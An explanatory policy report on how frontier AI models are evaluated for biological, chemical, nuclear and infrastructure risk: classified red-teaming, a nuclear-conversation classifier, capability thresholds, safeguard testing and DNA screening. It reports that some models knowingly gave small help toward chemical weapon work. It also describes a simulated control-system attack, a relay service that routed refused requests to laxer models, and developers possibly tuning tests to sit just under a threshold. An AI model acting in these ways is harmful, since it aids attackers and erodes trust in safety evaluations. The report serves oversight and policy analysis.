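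The Forum suggests that testing the security of nuclear facilities may therefore be more useful than testing AI models. That would suit its members, since plant operators and regulators would do the work instead of AI companies. The argument is still sound for terrorists but weaker for governments, because a government with its own nuclear industry may be able to produce nuclear material, and good technical advice could then save it years.

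Scarcity also protects less against radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, because hospitals and factories use radioactive sources. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, although governments control the trade in some of them. But an attacker who wants to hurt ten times as many people with a chemical generally needs far more of it, whereas a contagious pathogen can multiply and spread by itself.

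The workshops avoided the problem of secrecy by leaving out weapon design and considering only whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. Participants worried that a model might piece together scattered public information about a site, help plan an attack, or write convincing messages to deceive the staff. None of these abilities is specific to nuclear security, so tests for them would be much like tests for attacks on any other infrastructure. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed designing such tests without classified information as future work.

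### Nuclear tests behind closed doors

According to the Energy Department's *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE*, its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. On chemical and biological threats, the department only coordinates with other agencies.

The NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, six months before Biden's Memorandum 25 made the agency formally responsible for such tests. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The agency's experts looked for ways people could abuse the model, for instance to develop weapons. They were due to continue with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet until February 2025. In a classified setting, experts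 can include secrets in their questions and compare the answers with what they know.

Anthropic has disclosed which models the agency tested and when, but not how much relevant information the models could provide, so outsiders can't tell whether the results were reassuring or alarming. The scientists may have found that Claude provided nothing beyond what is in a physics textbook, or they may have found a serious problem and dealt with it privately. Disclosing that a model got a particular point wrong would reveal something about the right answer, but a one-line verdict on uplift would not.

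The secrecy also affects the developer, because employees without a clearance can't see the evidence behind a warning about their own model. They have to either trust the government's assessment or work from a simplified version of the evidence. Anthropic and the NNSA used a simplified version for the only part of their work with published results.

### A filter for nuclear conversations

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. It is meant to separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) contrasts a scientist asking about reactors with a spy probing for weapons secrets.

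After a year of red-teaming, NNSA staff wrote a list of warning signs that they could share with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier. Anthropic could not see the NNSA's secrets and did not want to give the agency its users' conversations, so it tested the classifier on invented prompts modeled on examples from the NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled the prompts correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

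The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were the 5.2% of concerning prompts that it missed, which made up 3.8% of the whole set, so about 73% of the prompts were concerning (3.8 ÷ 5.2 = 0.73). With 300 prompts, about 80 would have been harmless. Zero mistakes in 80 is a good result, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts would still have a 9% chance of achieving it.

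When real threats are rare, even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose that 100 of every million nuclear conversations are attempts to develop a weapon, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would catch about 95 of the attempts but also flag about 10,000 innocent conversations. A person or another system would then have to separate the two.

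Anthropic found false alarms when it applied the classifier to a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing those events. A second step, in which an AI system summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the results on the invented prompts, because the red-teamers did not write their questions to match the NNSA's list. But Anthropic did not publish how many of their questions the classifier missed.

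The 96% figure is often the only number in reports about this partnership, and it is easy to misread. It measures how well a filter recognizes a subject, not how much Claude could help someone build a weapon. The NNSA helped build the filter, which suggests that its experts thought some conversations were worth catching, but they might have helped purely as a precaution.

### Chemistry in the shadow of biology

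Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has published some of the few separate results on chemistry. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that models have "far surpassed" experts with doctorates on some parts of chemistry and biology. On the institute's private set of more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject, the best models beat the biologists' score by about 60%, while performance in chemistry was "quickly catching up."

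Part of the gap may come from how the institute measures it. Its chemists averaged 48% on their questions and its biologists 38% on theirs. A model that scored 60% on both sets would score 58% higher than the biologists but only 25% higher than the chemists. The questions cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique, so neither set measures the ability to make a weapon.

The UK AI Security Institute gives more detail on biology. It found that people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology procedure if they used AI rather than the internet alone. A comparable figure for a chemical procedure would be useful, because chemical and biological work fail in different ways.

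Developers tend to assess chemical and biological risks together. Anthropic has a lower threshold, CB-1, for help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2.

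A joint verdict reveals little about a model's chemical capabilities, because the model could reach the threshold through its biological capabilities alone. Some of the tests behind these verdicts are biological. In May 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 introduced an automated test for the higher threshold in which the model designs RNA sequences. OpenAI's troubleshooting tests for GPT-6 Astra also cover biological work.

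One published finding specifically about chemical weapons concerns models' willingness to help rather than their ability. According to the news site SOFX, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse when they operated a computer through its screen. Testers saw instances of "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development." A model can agree to help without being useful, so the finding is a reason to fix the safeguards but weak evidence that the models make chemical weapons easier to develop.

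### When a hacking test is a test of physical risk

Power stations and water plants use information technology (IT) systems for email, accounts and records, and operational technology (OT) systems to control pumps, valves and other equipment. A hacking test measures physical risk directly only if its simulated target includes OT and the model has to interfere with that OT to succeed.

Ordinary hacking tests are still relevant, because attackers often reach the equipment through the office network. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* describes an attack on a water utility near Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026. The attackers broke into the utility's IT and then tried to attack its OT. The security company Dragos found that they had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The case shows that the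 threat is real, but nobody knows how far the attackers would have got without AI.

The clearest test result on control systems comes from Cooling Tower, a UK AI Security Institute simulation that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May 2026 a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

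Earlier failures on Cooling Tower showed very little about whether the models could attack a control system. The first version of Mythos Preview that the UK AI Security Institute tested could not finish, but the institute said it had got stuck on the IT sections. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in the same way, according to The Decoder. These failures suggest that better ordinary hacking skills could be enough for a model to reach the physical equipment.

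Success in the simulation doesn't mean that Mythos Preview could shut down a real plant. The institute's simulated networks are small and have no defenders, and the model starts with access to the network. At a real plant, operators may notice the intrusion and take over by hand, and separate safety equipment may prevent damage.

An American exercise instead measured how quickly AI could help reproduce a cyberattack. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which belongs to the Energy Department, runs a test facility for CISA, the federal agency that protects infrastructure. The lab's researchers used a tool built on Claude to reproduce an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant. The lab's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that the exercise took three hours, while reconstructing such an attack usually takes weeks.

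The researchers wanted to help defenders, who need to repeat an attack to check that their repairs work. Anthropic called the exercise a proof of concept and acknowledged that AI could also increase the number of attackers able to pursue such targets. The participants were professionals reconstructing an attack from a description, and no comparison team did the same work without AI. The result is evidence that models can save experts a lot of time, but it doesn't show that a beginner could use one to attack a water plant.

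CAISI's public work has mostly covered IT systems. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps on a simulated corporate network and finished all of them in one of ten attempts. The assessment includes no control-system test. The NSA's benchmark under Order 14409 may include one, but it is classified.

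| Field | Lead federal agency | What is public | Kind of test | Strongest published finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | NIST center | Many scores from developers and outside groups, few recent federal ones | Benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift trials | Novices with AI outscored experts on virology questions |
| Chemistry | NIST center | A few scores, often merged with biology | Question sets, red-teaming | Claude Mythos 5 treated as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons |
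| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA | That tests took place, and one classifier's accuracy | Classified red-teaming, one trial of written attack plans | Material uplift in planning radiological attacks |
| Infrastructure | NIST center and NSA for cyber tests | Many hacking results, few on control systems | Simulated networks and plants | Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated control-system attack in 3 of 10 attempts |

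### Why biology dominates the public record

Far more has been published on biological risks than on chemical or nuclear ones. Biology is easier to test in the open than nuclear weapons, which could explain the gap between those two. Ease of testing is not the whole explanation, though, because chemists can also write questions and mark answers without a security clearance, and the NIST center has already produced a chemistry benchmark with the company Scale AI.

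The more likely reason for the difference between biology and chemistry is that officials and developers expect biology to do more harm. A pandemic could kill far more people than a chemical attack, but risk also depends on how likely each is. The cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make biological weapons but killed more than a dozen people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A chemical attack may be more likely than a biological one even if it is much less deadly, which is a good reason to publish separate results for chemistry.

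In the Amazon-led trial of attack planning, the model gave material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. A radiological attack would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic, so this finding doesn't overturn the case for putting biology first. But it does show that the field with the most published tests isn't necessarily the one where a model helps most.

Secrecy is enough to explain the lack of published results on nuclear weapons. The NNSA was testing Claude before the NIST center signed its first agreements with developers, and outsiders can't infer from the agency's silence that it found little. For infrastructure, few tests cover control systems, probably because a realistic simulated plant is expensive to build and few testers have one. The number of published tests is therefore a poor basis for ranking the dangers.

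## What follows from a worrying result?

When a test suggests that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, the model's developer decides how to respond. The leading developers have usually released such models with extra safeguards. Federal testers can warn a developer, but they can't make it delay a release or add safeguards. The government has firmer control over a later step, the purchase of synthetic DNA. Under a policy of November 2026, scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy from suppliers that check their orders.

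### High, Critical, CB-1 and CB-2

Developers compare test results with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have promised extra safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two for biology and chemistry. A model counts as "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and as "Critical" if it can enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the work through connected laboratory equipment without a human. OpenAI promised to have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a High model. For a Critical model, it promised them during development too, because an employee or a thief could misuse an unreleased model.

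By these definitions, OpenAI's judgments about GPT-6 Astra correspond to High but not Critical.

Anthropic's thresholds divide the risk in much the same way. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, says CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds," such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, reports that the CB-2 description used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams." It now requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

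Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold, because a model could greatly help a good team without replacing its best scientist. The older wording would have made it harder for Anthropic to place Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 while saying that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Before it had these thresholds, Anthropic used a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 says the company could not rule out level-3 uplift. As a precaution, Anthropic gave the model ASL-3 protections, including measures to stop it from helping with certain tasks in developing CBRN weapons. The company still uses the ASL name for the protections on some CB-1 models.

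Anthropic (2026) summarized the current classifications on October 2:

| Model | Classification | Biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1, below CB-2 | Filters against help with weapons, and limits on dual-use biology research |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | CB-1, below CB-2 | The same as Opus 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, below CB-2 | Same model as Fable 5.1, open only to approved users, with safeguards that leave room for life-science work |
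| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | CB-1, below CB-2 | Filters against help with weapons |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | CB-1, below CB-2 | Filters against help with weapons |

All five models are classified as CB-1, including Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work, so the classification no longer separates Anthropic's more dangerous new models from its less dangerous ones. The limits on dual-use research do separate them, because Anthropic applies those limits to the models closest to CB-2, although it says none has reached it.

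### How Anthropic decided about Mythos 5.1

The evidence on Mythos 5.1 was mixed. For known weapons, Anthropic said it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold. It classified Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 because the model was broadly more capable than earlier models that the company had already treated as CB-1 as a precaution. This is a sensible rule for choosing safeguards, but it means the classification does not show that novices with Mythos 5.1 would succeed.

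On automated tests related to novel weapons, Mythos 5.1 did modestly better than earlier models. It also did better on a protein design benchmark, scoring 46.0% compared with 42.4% for Opus 5 and 40.4% for Mythos 5. But experts who questioned the model found that it had few original ideas, poor strategic judgment, and a poor sense of how reliable its own technical advice was. Anthropic gave the experts' view more weight. It reasoned that these weaknesses would stop the model from replacing a scarce specialist, and concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2.

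*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) agreed with this conclusion but considered the evidence for it thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test of RNA sequence design understated the model's ability. Anthropic allowed the model $50 worth of text at list prices, while the two or three hours allowed to each human participant would cost $300 to $750 in wages, by the reviewers' figures. Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its finding on weapons, although METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had checked its finding on automated AI research.

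Anthropic had good reason not to rely on a single score. In one part of a test on RNA, the smaller Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of sequences better than Mythos 5.1, but Haiku then struggled to use its predictions to design anything. A rule based on the prediction score alone would have classed the weaker model as more dangerous.

### What a federal finding can change

If testers at CAISI think a new model is more dangerous than its developer says, they can show the company their results in confidence while there is still time to act on them. The company can repeat the test, strengthen its filters, restrict the model to approved users or postpone the release. It can also disagree and release the model anyway, since no agency licenses AI models.

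The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not given any agency broad authority over AI. The only federal biosafety program with enforceable legal penalties regulates the dangerous agents and toxins on a set list, so it does not cover what a chatbot says about them.

The government has stronger powers. It banned Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and later lifted the ban, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. But no published rule specifies which biological test result would lead officials to impose another ban.

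When testers report a weakness confidentially, the company can repair it before attackers hear of it. Companies are also more open with testers who won't embarrass them. But outsiders can't tell whether the company repaired anything. A federal warning therefore has the most influence on a company that already wants to be careful, or that fears having to explain in court why it ignored the government.

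### Should the response be fixed in advance?

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) says he thinks officials should agree on their response before a worrying result arrives. He recalls learning in 2023 that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi's team had already decided that sustained spread between people would be their signal to act. Emergency room data showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised waiting.

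He wants the same discipline for AI. In his view, a dangerous threshold was crossed in 2026 but nothing happened, because nobody had decided what should follow. He proposes three triggers, each with a response:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgment | Independent red-teaming of models before release |
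| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories, and of benchtop DNA machines |

Panjabi is looking for signs that AI is making it easier for people to do in a laboratory what they already know how to do in theory, which is a better thing to look for than most test scores. A chatbot's answer to a dangerous question would not be a trigger.

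However, most of his responses would have to be in place before anyone could notice the triggers. A supplier can't recognize an AI-generated sequence without tracing tools, and independent red-teaming is one of the main ways to learn that a model can replace an expert's judgment. His list works better as an argument for building these systems now than as a plan for responding after a trigger occurs.

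AI's biological ability is also harder to define than an outbreak, in which public health officials can count infected people and trace who infected whom. Whether AI has already set off Panjabi's first trigger depends on how one interprets that trigger. Novices with AI have outscored experts on written laboratory problems, but in the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely than the control group to finish the main tasks.

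A trigger based on a particular score can also be unreliable, because tests go out of date within months and a developer under pressure could tune a model or a test so that the score falls just below the threshold. According to *Section 2*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

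But an overall assessment makes it easier for a company to explain away a worrying result, especially when a competitor is about to release a similar model. A written threshold gives only limited protection if the company can rewrite it, as the change to CB-2 shows.

Requiring stronger protections unless the danger can be ruled out would avoid some of the problems on both sides. Anthropic followed this rule with Opus 4 in 2025, when it applied stronger protections even though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. Such a rule settles the response in advance and lets evaluators consider all the evidence. It would be more credible if someone other than the developer decided whether the danger had been ruled out. A government would need a new law to impose it.

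### Testing the safeguards

A capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker one with none, so developers test ability and safeguards separately. Anthropic ran its weapons tests on Mythos 5.1, which lacks Fable 5.1's additional biology safeguards. An ordinary user of Fable 5.1 should therefore get much less help than the results suggest.

Safeguard testers measure how often a system refuses dangerous and harmless requests. They also try to find out how much skill and time a determined person would need to get past the safeguards, because an attacker who can keep trying may succeed even if the system refuses most dangerous requests. If a filter missed 1% of dangerous requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts are not independent, and a company that notices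 99 blocked requests can close the account. Testers therefore need to examine the whole system, including the filter and the staff and software that watch for suspicious patterns.

Some companies pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biological protections, meaning a single method that works on many forbidden questions. An unclaimed prize is reassuring only if enough skilled people tried to win it.

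Developers rely on the results when they decide whether to release a model. Anthropic called the remaining catastrophic risk from Mythos 5.1 and known weapons "low but not negligible," a judgment that depends on the safeguards working.

### The scientists Anthropic cut off

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on September 10, 2026, describes people whose use of Claude the company had stopped. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes hacking, fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons as well as biology. The company chose cases it considered especially notable, so they are not typical of misuse.

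Five of the cases involved research on viruses or toxins that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the people involved were working scientists. Anthropic did not name them and said it could not "assert that they intended harm." The company considered the cases evidence of what its models can do, but said they could not show that anyone would ever use those abilities to make a weapon.

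*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, although the work was linked to a military research institute. The request came through an intermediary service that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and passed refused requests to AI models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later regained access under new identities.

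In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher from using its more capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. The safeguards reduced the help available in both cases, but both people still had access to an AI model.

These cases provide information about who actually tries to use a model for risky work, which tests before release cannot. Most biological tests concern novices, yet all five cases involved scientists. Anthropic chose the cases, and scientists' requests may be easier to recognize, so the cases don't show that novices are harmless. They do suggest that testers should pay more attention to how much models help people who already have scientific training.

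Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts that might be cause for concern, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Vaccine researchers study many of the same questions, and the company could not tell which of the scientists, if any, meant harm.

Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs at the Pentagon under President Obama, wants only trusted researchers to have access to such capable models. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), he argues that Russia, China and North Korea still develop biological weapons and that the United States should deny their scientists this help. Vetting users is probably better than guessing a stranger's intentions from a conversation. But scientists at small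 institutions and in poorer countries may find it harder to prove that they can be trusted, and vetting would work only if no comparable model were freely available.

### Models that nobody can take back

All these responses require the developer to keep control of the model. A company can update the filters on its own servers, close accounts, or withdraw a model that proves more dangerous than expected. It cannot do any of this to copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals, and the developer has no record of what they ask when they run it on their own computers.

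A worrying result is most useful before an open-weight model's release. Afterward, the developer can only withhold the next one. American officials have even less influence over foreign models. ChinaTalk observes that Chinese developers publish more of their models, which makes the risks harder to govern through safeguards built into the models.

Open-weight models may also limit how long restrictions on closed models can help. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading American models by eight months overall. If open-weight models trail by the same amount in dangerous biological ability, filters on closed models would delay the spread of a new ability by only about that long. That delay could still be valuable if governments used it to prepare.

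Publishing a model lets outside scientists study it closely and lets a hospital run it without sending patients' records to another company. A developer that wants these benefits can limit the risk by giving vetted researchers the model first. Testing a published model is still worthwhile because it warns the people who guard the physical steps about what everyone can now do.

### Checking orders for DNA

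Critics of model testing can argue that the effort should go to those physical steps instead. A design is harmless until someone makes it, and many projects would depend on DNA from a commercial supplier. A check by the supplier works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open model or a textbook.

Many DNA suppliers have voluntarily screened orders for years. They compare each requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check that the customer is legitimate, and then fill, delay or reject the order. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports. Their support is partly convenient for them, since most of the burden would fall on DNA companies. But FAI, which helped organize the letter,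 says in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too.

The White House issued a national screening policy on November 5, 2026. It replaced a 2024 framework which, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, also applied to research with federal life-science funding. The main advance is that the government will now verify the screening and punish violations. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the requirements:

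- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must check customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has verified.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
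- Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy comes fully into force in October 2027. It does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so it presumably would not cover a terrorist group. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

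*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, gives three American specialists' views of new U.S. rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy but saw its exemption for short sequences as a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from a supplier.

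The policy also applies only in the United States, and about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt American standards anyway to keep access to American customers.

Congress could close the domestic gap. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. NTI wants the next Congress to combine it with a similar House bill, H.R. 10197.

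Even with a law, some suppliers would probably fail to comply. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would order from them. For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

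### The 2026 policy on risky research

Another federal policy, from July 2026, restricts laboratory work by ending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research." This includes work that could make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, and that could have serious consequences for society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions with federal funding must review all their life-science research for these risks, including work on agents that no official list names. Covering unlisted agents is useful when AI tools can propose designs that nobody has seen before.

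The policy covers a plan to make such an agent from a computer-generated design. It generally does not cover purely computational research, including the development of AI models that could design such agents, according to the Congressional Research Service. The exception is work that involves a country or organization of concern. The November screening policy imposes duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. Neither policy would require a company to test a biological design tool before publishing it.

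### Why screening doesn't replace testing

The argument for physical checkpoints is strongest for open-weight models, where a developer's safeguards do little. The argument is probably also right that, within biology, making every supplier screen its orders would do more to prevent an attack than another set of written virology questions would.

But screening depends on knowing what to look for. In October 2025, researchers showed in computer tests that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could pass suppliers' screening software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies had released fixes before the study appeared, and that the researchers had not shown the redesigned proteins to be dangerous. The companies could make those fixes because someone had tested what AI design tools could do. The software will fall behind unless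 someone keeps testing those tools as they improve.

DNA screening also does nothing about chemical weapons, radioactive material or attacks on power grids. Officials can't use it to learn whether novices are getting better at the laboratory work that follows a purchase, which is part of what they need to know to decide how strict the checks should be.

In its June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) accordingly asked governments for both testing and stronger defenses. Doing both is more sensible but costs more. NIST houses the testing center and also has to write the screening standards, verify the software and test the suppliers. According to NTI, the November policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding." Without new money, NIST may have to choose between these duties and its work on AI models.
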